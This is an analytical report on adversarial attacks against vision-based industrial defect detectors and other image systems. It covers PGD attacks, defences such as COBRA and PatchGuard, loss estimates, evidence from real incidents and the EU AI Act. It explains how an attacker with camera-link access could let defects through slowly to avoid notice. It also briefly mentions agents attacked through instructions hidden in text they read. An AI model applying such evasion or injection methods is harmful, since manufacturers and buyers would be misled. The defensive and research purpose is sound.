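The Philips classifiers learned from hundreds of pictures of faulty products. Many factories can't collect that many because a well-run line makes few faulty parts. Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions*, point out that defects vary in size, position, texture and colour, and that new kinds can appear after the inspection system is in use. An anomaly detector trains only on images of good parts and gives each new image a score for how unusual it looks. The factory rejects parts that score above a threshold.

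The usual test is MVTec AD, a public collection that covers 15 kinds of product and material, including screws, pills, zips, leather and carpet. In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) count 4,096 images of good items and 1,258 of faulty ones. Researchers typically train a separate detector for each category and average the results. Several detectors now average more than 99% AUROC on clean images.

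### How PatchCore scores an image

PatchCore is the standard point of comparison for these detectors. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, describe how it and its successors work. A network that has already learned to recognise everyday photographs turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. The program collects these lists from pictures of good parts in a memory bank, M. For each patch p of a new image, it then looks for the closest match in the bank:

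d(p) = min over m in M of distance(p, m)

A patch showing a scratch has no close match in the bank, so its distance is larger than that of a patch of clean metal. The image's score depends on its most unusual patches, because a small scratch would barely change an average over the whole image. Khan and Krawczyk's own detector divides an image into 1,024 patches and averages the largest 1% of the distances, or about ten of them.

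This rule should make false rejects easier to cause than missed defects. An attacker can get a good part rejected by making only about ten patches look strange, but getting a scratched part accepted requires bringing nearly every patch along the scratch close to an entry in the bank.

### Pushing the scores in both directions

The standard attack is PGD with the anomaly score, A, in place of a classifier's loss:

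xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + y · α · sign(∇ₓ A(xᵗ)))

The new symbol y is +1 for a good part and −1 for a faulty one, so each step raises the scores of good parts and lowers those of faulty parts.

Because the attack changes the scores of both good and faulty parts, AUROC can fall far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Suppose three good parts score 1, 2 and 3, and three faulty ones score 4, 5 and 6. The faulty part scores higher in all nine possible pairs of a faulty part and a good one, so AUROC is 100%. If an attack changes the good parts' scores to 4, 5 and 6 and the faulty parts' to 1, 2 and 5.5, only two of the nine pairs are still in the right order, and AUROC falls to 22%. The factory can't fix this by reversing the detector's answers, because the detector would then misclassify every part that hadn't been attacked.

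This test overstates how far a real attack would lower AUROC, because an attacker would usually alter only one of the two groups. But a fall to 50% could be enough to defeat the detector. At that level, faulty parts can score the same as ordinary good ones, and any threshold that accepts most good parts would then accept most faulty parts too.

### Near-perfect detectors with two brightness levels of noise

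Mirzaei and colleagues attacked a range of detectors with 1,000 PGD steps from ten random starting points. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and could change each pixel by up to 2/255. The table shows average AUROC on MVTec. COBRA is the team's detector, and ZARND and PrincipaLS are earlier ones designed to resist attack.

| Detector | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
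| ReContrast | 99.5% | 6.1% |
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 7.2% |
| DRAEM | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| ZARND | 71.6% | 30.1% |
| PrincipaLS | 63.6% | 24.4% |
| COBRA, ordinary training | 95.2% | 5.8% |
| COBRA, adversarial training | 89.1% | 75.1% |

At 7.2%, PatchCore ranks the faulty part above the good one in about one pair in 14.

A separate group found the same weakness. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked five other detectors with the same limit on MVTec's toothbrush pictures. The detectors scored between 85.3% and 100% on clean images, and all five fell to 0%. That is only one category, but it makes it unlikely that the collapse comes from a quirk in one team's code. Newer designs do little better. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, allowed changes of up to 8/255 and report that GLASS fell from 99.9%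 to 6.7% and GLAD from 99.3% to 11.8%. (Nafez also worked on COBRA, so these two papers aren't independent of each other.)

An attacker is more likely to have full knowledge of this kind of detector than of most commercial models. PatchCore's network is publicly available, and only the memory bank belongs to the factory. A rival who buys a box of the product could photograph the good parts and build a similar bank, though the lighting and camera would be different. The rival would still need access to the camera link to carry out an attack.

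### Training on invented defects

Adversarial training is difficult for anomaly detectors because they have no images of faulty parts to train on. When Nafez and colleagues applied adversarial training to PatchCore, AUROC under attack rose only from 3.9% to 14.3%, and AUROC on clean images fell from 99.1% to 92.3%.

COBRA gets around this by distorting pictures of good parts. It applies at least two distortions in random order, such as pasting a piece of the picture elsewhere, erasing a rectangle, shuffling the four quarters, blurring heavily or rotating. Some distortions do no visible damage, since a round washer looks the same after a rotation, so COBRA checks each result. For this it uses a separate network, trained to tell the distortions apart, and a statistical model of how that network represents good parts. It keeps a distorted picture only if the model assigns it a lower likelihood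 than about 95% of the good ones, and otherwise distorts it again.

These invented defects account for most of COBRA's resistance to attack. Without them, the detector scored 57.6% on clean images and 10.8% under attack. With cutting and pasting as the only distortion, it already scored 86.2% and 70.8%. Using all the distortions but skipping the check gave only 76.0% and 68.2%, because some of those distortions don't reliably do damage, whereas cutting and pasting does.

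The training objective is a form of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place similar pictures close together. For each picture x, the program makes two lightly altered copies, x₁ and x₂, and a damaged version, x̃. Leaving out a sum over the copies, the loss is:

L = −log [ (exp(s(x₁, x₂)/t) − exp(s(x₁, x̃)/t)) / Σₖ exp(s(x₁, xₖ)/t) ]

Here s measures how similar the network finds two pictures, t is a constant, and the sum runs over x₂ and the other pictures in the training batch. The loss falls when the two copies become more alike and when the damaged version becomes less like them. (It has no value if the damaged version is the more similar one, so a working program needs a safeguard for that case.)

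Without the subtracted term, this is the ordinary contrastive loss, which pushes every picture away from all the others. Much of that pushing separates one good screw from another, which doesn't help find defects. COBRA's loss keeps this push but also directly pushes each good part away from its damaged version. During training, a ten-step PGD attack searches for changes that raise the loss, and the network learns to treat the attacked picture as another copy of the same part. A second term trains a simple classifier to separate pictures of good parts from pictures of damaged ones.

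With the ordinary contrastive loss, AUROC under attack was 58.7%. The new loss raised it to 68.2%, and adding the classifier raised it to 75.1%. When inspecting a part, COBRA compares the whole image with images of good parts from training and bases the score on the closest match, much as PatchCore does for each patch.

### Ten points of accuracy every day

On clean images, COBRA's AUROC is ten points below PatchCore's. Adversarial training accounts for about six of those points, since the same detector scores 95.2% with ordinary training, and the rest of the design accounts for the other four. Adversarial training also increased the training time on MVTec from 9 hours to 95.

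A factory that is rarely attacked pays this price for very little. Let q be the share of days on which somebody attacks the line. COBRA loses 10.0 points on a normal day and gains 67.9 on a day under attack, so the two detectors have the same average when:

10.0 × (1 − q) = 67.9 × q, which gives q ≈ 12.8%

By this measure, COBRA is the better choice only for a factory that is under attack more than one day in eight.

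AUROC doesn't measure financial losses, which could be large even from a single bad day. A more practical figure is the share of good parts a detector rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of defects. Mirzaei and colleagues report that this share is 18.5% for COBRA on clean images and 36.8% under attack. PatchCore's AUROC would correspond to about 4.5% on clean images if the scores of good and faulty parts followed bell curves of equal width.

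On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, 1% of them faulty, COBRA would reject about 1,830 good parts a day and PatchCore about 450. If rechecking a part costs 50 cents, COBRA's extra rejections would cost roughly €170,000 over 250 working days. With one attack every ten years, COBRA would have to prevent a loss of €1.7 million each time to pay for itself. A medical device recall could cost that much, but a batch of parts with crooked logos wouldn't. Most manufacturers would do better to spend the money on securing the camera link.

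The drop in performance on clean pictures also varies widely between products. COBRA scores 100% on clean pictures of bottles and toothbrushes, so a factory that makes those loses no performance by using it. On pills it scores 57.7%, which is barely better than guessing and too low for any pill manufacturer to use, while PatchCore scores 96.6%.

### The carpet that improved under attack

One result in COBRA's favour, on carpet, can't be right as it stands. COBRA scores 60.7% on clean images and 84.9% under attack, but its score under the strongest possible attack can't be higher than its clean score, because an attacker could leave every image unchanged.

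The attack itself may have failed. PGD normally keeps the last image it reaches, even if an earlier one was more damaging, so if training has made the gradients misleading, the final image can be less damaging than the starting one. But misleading gradients alone would be expected to make the ranking more random, and this attack improved it by 24 points.

The network may also have learned to recognise the attack's noise instead of the defect. The attack pushes good and faulty images in opposite directions, so the noise can reveal which is which, and COBRA trains on images altered in a similar way. Researchers call this problem label leaking and know it mainly from one-step attacks.

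The error may instead be in the reporting. Somebody may have swapped the two figures or taken them from different training runs. The averages in the table, 89.1% and 75.1%, are consistent with the carpet figures as printed, so any swap must have happened before the team calculated the averages.

A similar result for handwritten digits suggests that the clean figure is the wrong one. With the digit 1 as the good product, COBRA scored 39.9% on clean images, 99.3% under PGD, 99.6% under an attack that uses no gradients and 98.3% under a third method. Misleading gradients can't explain the 99.6%, because that attack doesn't use them. Carpet isn't a hard category either, since PatchCore scores 98.7% on it and Khan and Krawczyk's defended detector scored 100% after seeing one picture of good carpet. A failed training run or a mistake in the clean test therefore seems more likely than noise improving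 the carpet detector, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

Capping the attacked carpet score at 60.7% lowers COBRA's average under attack only from 75.1% to 73.5%. The average also falls as expected when the attacker is allowed larger changes, to 56.1% at a limit of 4/255 and 34.2% at 8/255. COBRA is clearly much harder to fool than PatchCore when the changes are small. A greater concern is that the attack may also have missed stronger changes in other categories, where the scores wouldn't reveal the problem because the attacked score is below the clean one.

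Only one independent repetition of COBRA's tests seems to exist, and it is weak evidence that anyone has reproduced the scores. Khan and Krawczyk write that they re-ran COBRA with 20 PGD steps, but their results match the original ones from 1,000 steps to the decimal, both on MVTec and on VisA, another collection of industrial images. Two separate runs with different attacks would hardly agree so exactly.

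### Robustness at a lower price

PatchGuard also trains on invented defects, but it first locates the object and damages only that, which lets it label exactly the patches that should count as faulty. Nafez and colleagues report 88.1% on clean MVTec images and 71.1% under a 1,000-step attack with a limit of 8/255, four times the limit used for COBRA. Khan and Krawczyk's figures for PatchGuard, 92.7% and 68.3%, do differ from the original ones, which makes them more convincing as a replication. PatchGuard resists larger changes than COBRA, but it is still six to eleven points below PatchCore on clean images.

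Cleaning the image first would avoid retraining the detector, and simple filters protected the Philips classifier against one attack, but with an anomaly detector, cleaning can also remove the defect. Cao and colleagues put a diffusion model, which adds random noise to a picture and then removes it, in front of an existing detector. On toothbrushes, light cleaning left the score at 95.0% on unattacked images but gave only 47.8% under attack. Heavier cleaning reduced these scores to 74.7% and 34.2%. They then used the difference between the original and the cleaned picture as the anomaly score, so that a scratch the model erases counts as evidence of a defect. They report that this detector resists attacks and does about as well as leading detectors on unattacked images.

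Khan and Krawczyk also avoid most of the loss on clean images. Their detector works like PatchCore, but uses DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network, and needs only a few pictures of good parts. As an image changes, a patch's closest match in the memory bank can jump to a different stored patch, which makes the gradient erratic. They therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and computed the attack on that network. With four good pictures per category and a limit of 8/255, the attack reduced AUROC on MVTec from 97.5% to 25.8%.

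Their defence shifts the image by a few random pixels, so that the attacker's noise no longer lines up with the patches, and takes the median result of eight such views. A second small network makes altered patches look more like clean ones. The defended detector scored 97.7% on clean images and 76.2% under the same attack. It scored 67.1% under an attack designed to counter the defence, which is the better estimate of how it would perform against a serious opponent. On MPDD, a collection of metal parts, the same kind of attack reduced its score to 55.4%, not much better than guessing.

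These results suggest that a detector can resist attacks without losing ten points of clean AUROC, but the attack may have been too weak to prove it. It reduced the undefended detector only to 25.8%, while 1,000 steps at the same limit reduced PatchCore to 3.9%. DINOv2 may be harder to fool, or the small network may have guided the attack poorly.

### Detectors that work from a description

Some recent detectors need no training pictures of the product. They use CLIP, which matches pictures with text, to compare an image with descriptions of good and damaged items. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) compares two of them, WinCLIP and AnomalyCLIP, and concludes that such models have fundamentally changed industrial inspection because they find defects without extensive retraining. That helps factories that often change products, but it doesn't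 show whether the detectors resist attacks.

Indirect evidence suggests that defect detectors built on CLIP would be vulnerable. Adversarial images fool CLIP, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes adversarial training with detailed captions to counter them. If a detector used an unmodified public version of CLIP, an attacker would already have most of the target model, an even greater advantage than in the GeoThreat attack on satellite pictures. Nafez and colleagues tested MuSc, a detector that also needs no set of good examples because it compares unlabelled images with one another. Under attack, its AUROC for marking the faulty pixels fell from 97.3% to 4.6%.

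CLIP might also help detect attacks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses it to recognise attacked images without training on examples of attacks. Some of its text prompts clearly separated clean images from altered ones for most attacks, but DeepFool was among the hardest to detect. The tests used everyday photographs. On a production line, the attack detector would need a very low false alarm rate, and an attacker who knew about it could design the attack to fool it too.

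## Which failures cost most, and why the settings differ

A factory can't work out the cost of an attack from an AUROC of 7%, and a tax office can't work it out from the share of pools that a model misses. Each also needs to know how many decisions the attacker can affect, what a wrong one costs and how long the errors continue. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate:

loss = N · r · e · c · D + R

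N is the number of items a day that the model could misjudge in the way the attacker wants, and r is the share of them that the attacker can reach. The attack raises the error rate by e, and each extra error costs c. D is the number of days until somebody discovers the attack. R is the cost of the response, such as retraining the model and rechecking old results.

### 700 missed defects a day

All the figures in this example are invented. A factory makes 100,000 parts a day, and 1% of them, or 1,000, are faulty. Its inspection model normally catches 98% of the faulty parts and misses 20. An attacker who controls the camera link lowers the detection rate to 30%, so the model misses 700. If a missed defect costs €50, the daily cost rises from €1,000 to €35,000. The attack therefore adds:

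1,000 × 1 × 0.68 × €50 = €34,000 a day

After 20 days, the total is €740,000, including €60,000 for the response. If the attacker had reached only one of four identical stations, r would be 0.25 and the total would be €230,000.

The factory can reduce D fairly cheaply by having staff check some accepted parts by hand. Suppose they check 50 a day. Normally about one accepted part in 5,000 is faulty, but under attack it is one in 142. The chance of finding at least one faulty part in a day's sample therefore rises from 1% to 30%, and staff would find the first after a little over three days on average. If they checked 500 parts a day, the chance would be 97%.

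Staff would notice this attack even sooner from the reject bin, which would receive 300 faulty parts a day instead of 980. A patient attacker would let through fewer, say an extra 50 a day. That would cost the factory only about €2,500 a day, and the drop in rejects on any single day could pass for normal variation. Over 200 days, the loss would reach €500,000, far more than the blatant attack would cost if staff noticed it on the first day.

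The formula assumes that every error costs the same, which stops being true if the manufacturer has to recall the product. The manufacturer usually can't tell which parts are faulty without getting them back, so it pays for the good ones too. Recalling twenty days of production, or two million parts, at €3 each would cost €6 million whether the model had missed 700 defects a day or 70, so in a recall the discovery time matters more than the error rate. The inspection studies measure errors but not money, so a manufacturer has to use its own figures for scrap and recall costs.

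### Errors that somebody can catch or reverse

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the attacker targets the good parts. The false-reject rate rises from 1% to 70%, and the line discards about 68,000 more good parts a day. At €2 each, they cost about €137,000 a day, four times as much as the missed defects. But the bins overflow, and staff switch the station off within the hour. If the line runs around the clock, the factory has lost about €5,700 in parts, plus the cost of inspecting by hand until the station works again.

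A wrong farm payment can go unnoticed for a year or more, but the agency can reclaim it. If the agency wrongly pays €5,000 and later recovers 90%, it loses €500 plus the cost of pursuing the farmer. Until the money is recovered, the farmer has it, so the public budget's loss is the farmer's gain, whereas nobody gains when a factory scraps a good part.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Drawing on the official accident report, Zhang and colleagues report that the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each change made the software discard the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. No attacker was involved. Uber later changed the software, and investigators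 reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. The fix was evidently feasible, but nobody can reverse a collision, so the loss came almost entirely from c, the cost of a single error.

### The seven cases side by side

The table covers deliberate deception only. The discovery times are estimates based on how each system works, because no study has measured them.

| Case | Access needed | Strongest evidence | Who pays first | Time to discovery | Reversible? | Independent check |
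|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles seen from the air | The vehicle or the ground beside it | Field trials with mixed results | Whoever relies on the count | Seconds on video, days with still pictures | Usually | Another camera or angle |
| Satellite image files | The file | Digital tests | Lender or commodity buyer | Days, until the next pass | Until money changes hands | A second satellite with separate delivery |
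| Images for tax, farm payments and insurance | One's own property or photograph | Documented concealment from human investigators | Public budget or insurer | Months to years | Mostly | Site visit, permits, land register |
| Satellite radar | The ground or ship | Simulations | Bank, insurer or coastal state | Hours to never | Rarely, once a ship has left | Optical image from the same time |
| Road radar | The roadside or another vehicle | Field trials | Drivers and their insurers | Seconds, but perhaps never the cause | Not after a crash | Camera or lidar |
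| Philips part classifiers | Camera link or server | Digital tests on factory pictures | Manufacturer, then buyer | Under an hour for false rejects, weeks for missed defects | Until the parts ship | Hand-checked samples |
| Anomaly detectors | Camera link | Digital tests on public pictures | Manufacturer, then buyer | The same | The same | Hand-checked samples or a functional test |

An attack's success rate is a poor guide to the harm it does. Anomaly detectors fail almost completely under attack, but if they are checking logos, the result for the manufacturer is mainly some returned products. A false radar echo that works once, for a few seconds, may be enough to injure someone. Collisions and defects in safety-critical parts do the most harm per error. One sanctioned oil cargo or one recall can involve more money than thousands of hidden pools at about €204 a year each.

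The harm also depends on how many decisions rely on one model or file. A patch on a car's roof hides only that car, but one altered file at a satellite company could mislead every customer who buys the image. Reaching more customers takes the attacker no extra work, although it also gives more people a chance to notice the alteration.

Severity also depends on whether the company that runs the model pays for its mistakes. A steel mill has little financial reason to pay for a more robust model if its customers can't prove where a defect came from. A home insurer has more incentive to correct errors that favour the customer than to correct wrongly rejected roofs, because the homeowner bears most of the cost of a wrong rejection.

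### Five weeks without new cars

The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover gives a rough idea of what an intruder in a manufacturer's computer systems can cost, though it wasn't an attack on a vision model. The company stopped production on 1 September and, in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 23 September, extended the pause to 1 October to plan a phased restart. The British factories normally make about 1,000 cars a day, according to Hallam (2025) in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*.

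The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses such incidents, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. The estimate comes from a model, not audited accounts. In a statement quoted by teiss, the Centre warns that the loss could be higher if the attack seriously affected the systems that control the factories.

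Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* also cites a Reuters report that analysts estimated losses of about £50 million a week during the shutdown. Five weeks at that rate comes to £250 million, about an eighth of the Centre's figure. The two estimates probably measure different things. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the Centre counts the suppliers' lost business, the response to the incident and the rebuilding of computer systems. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the Centre didn't expect production to recover fully until January 2026.

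At €34,000 a day, the hypothetical parts factory would take more than 150 years of undetected attack to lose as much. An attack on one inspection station is unlikely to cause a stoppage on this scale, because staff can switch the station off and inspect by hand. So an intruder who has already reached a factory's servers and wants to extort money or cause damage has little reason to spend weeks subtly altering pictures of soothers. Those changes are worth the work only to someone who needs production to continue, such as an insider who wants a particular bad batch to ship.

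### RAND's case for cheaper methods

In RAND's study of military AI, Zhang and colleagues make a broader version of this argument, concluding that an adversary who wants to hide something can often use methods that are cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial examples. Their only direct comparison used audio, testing a network that identified 100 Mandarin speakers from recordings with an average accuracy of 82%.

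| Change to the recording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise (the adversarial attack) | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements a recording stores per second of sound. Reducing it by 10% did significant damage, though listeners couldn't hear the difference.

This comparison understates what the adversarial attack can do, because its inventors designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise a speaker. When the team used it for its original purpose, it could succeed every time. The crude changes also left clear traces in the signal, so a defender could detect them more easily. However, the adversarial attack required full knowledge of the model and stopped working after the recording passed through a loudspeaker or radio link. Zhang and colleagues also cite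 a newer method that works over the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory trials, and write that attacks on speech systems could be approaching practical use.

The argument applies well to cars and pools, because a garage or a tarpaulin hides them from people as well as models. It's less convincing for vehicles that have to stay in view, such as a lorry crossing a monitored site. Covering the number plate wouldn't stop a camera from counting the lorry.

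The same argument applies to satellite files and factory images, since an intruder can simply swap the image or change the result. It also applies to suppliers, who can polish out a scratch.

Satellite radar is a harder test of the argument that attackers have better options than adversarial attacks. Zhang and colleagues at RAND considered three ordinary ways to hide an object from the radar and found none of them practical in general. An object can sit behind something larger, but this works only if the radar is on the right side. Interference from power lines might hide a small stationary object, and radar-absorbing paint is very expensive. They also reject reflectors, which are much cheaper. The argument still holds at sea, because a ship's crew has better options that don't involve radar, such as false papers. RAND didn't examine those options.

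On the road, the adversarial method can be the cheap option, as with the $10 metal objects that hid a parked car from radar. An insurance fraudster doesn't need them, but they might appeal to someone who wants to cause an accident and avoid suspicion. No ordinary method is clearly cheaper for that purpose, so lack of motive protects people on the road more than cost does.

RAND also limited its study to attempts to hide things. It left decoys for future work, although it recognised that many false detections could overwhelm the people who check them. Its conclusion therefore doesn't cover attacks that make a system detect cars or buildings that aren't there, or make a factory line reject good parts.

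### What attackers have been caught doing

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement that real attackers prefer simpler methods. Some of its authors worked at Meta and at security companies, and it includes three case studies. Facebook's spam detector has four layers of defence, and the upper layers, which don't necessarily use machine learning, stop most attacks. Phishing pages got past a commercial detector with simple tricks that attackers have known for decades. In a competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, which suggests that the time people spend can be a greater burden for attackers than the queries.

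In a poster about the study, Apruzzese and colleagues say they found no evidence of gradient-based adversarial examples in the case studies, but admit they can't prove there were none. They also quote a comment that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without obvious traces, rather than computing an adversarial example. That comment predates AI systems that can write much of such a tool, so the difference in cost may now be smaller.

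*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, so its statement isn't a separate finding. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) draws on separate experience evaluating the security of complete systems already in use, and found that attackers had other options besides adversarial examples.

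In surveys, people who build AI systems report few attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), about 17% of roughly 140 practitioners reported that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only three described evasion, the use of adversarial examples. In one case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. The other two cases, the closest to the systems discussed here, were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

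Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. 4.1% described a system open to a white-box attack, and 34.6% described one open to a black-box attack. About 29% of the systems allowed outsiders at least 100 queries, though many published black-box attacks need more than 100. A quarter of the practitioners gave outsiders no access to the model, the data or the results. A factory inspection station normally belongs in this last group, while a website that accepts claim photographs is much more exposed.

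The survey covered AI systems of all kinds, and only 9.2% of the participants' companies were in the car industry or supplied it. Participants also reported only the access they knew about. The real exposure may be greater, because an undetected theft of a supplier's password or an unprotected camera cable that nobody had noticed wouldn't appear in the answers.

Incident collections are harder to interpret than surveys. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to a tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it covers AI harms of every kind. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025), so the database omits attacks that nobody noticed. Factories also have little reason to publicise the attacks they discover.

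The research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them taken from ATLAS. It found that academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, that others wouldn't have achieved a realistic attacker's goal, and that ordinary security measures could largely have prevented still others.

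In one ATLAS case, MITRE reports that an attack on a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority cost more than $77 million. MITRE calls it an adversarial attack, but the attackers may not have computed changes to pixels. The people who tried to fool ID.me, for example, used masks and deepfakes. The case is still good evidence that criminals attack image recognition when they can supply the image and the reward is large.

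The newer field of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, shows a similar gap between demonstrations and harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. In 89 of them, researchers demonstrated attacks on released products, mostly by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Of the 72 that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker. The counts are partly skewed because researchers publish their attacks and criminals don't. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) likewise contrasts the extensive literature on AI security with relatively few documented incidents, but it still recommends preparing for attacks because their impact could be high.

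Simple tricks evidently work, and criminals use them where they can. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has used a computed adversarial example against a satellite service, a car radar or a production line. Most evidence of real attacks comes from spam, phishing and identity checks, where defenders see many attacks and study them closely. A factory that never compares its model's decisions with a hand-checked sample wouldn't know whether it had been attacked.

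### The AI Act's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum success rate for these attacks. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial, because not every attack is possible against every system. Their reading is sensible, since a provider shouldn't have to reduce accuracy on clean images to stop an attack that nobody could carry out. But it also makes it easier for a provider to decide too readily that a threat doesn't apply.

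Most of the systems compared here probably fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home insurance. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, states that systems tax authorities use in administrative proceedings shouldn't count as high-risk law-enforcement tools. That appears to cover the French pool search. The list includes decisions on essential public benefits, but payments based on farmland are unlikely to qualify. Software that counts cars for planners isn't listed, although safety components used to manage road traffic are.

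The EU AI Act leaves vehicles, including their radar, to EU vehicle-safety law, and future rules under that law must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Aviation-security equipment, such as airport scanners, gets similar treatment. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The duty isn't in force yet, even for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Ordinary quality inspection is in neither group, so a factory that wants its supplier to test an inspection model against attacks will usually have to put that in the contract.
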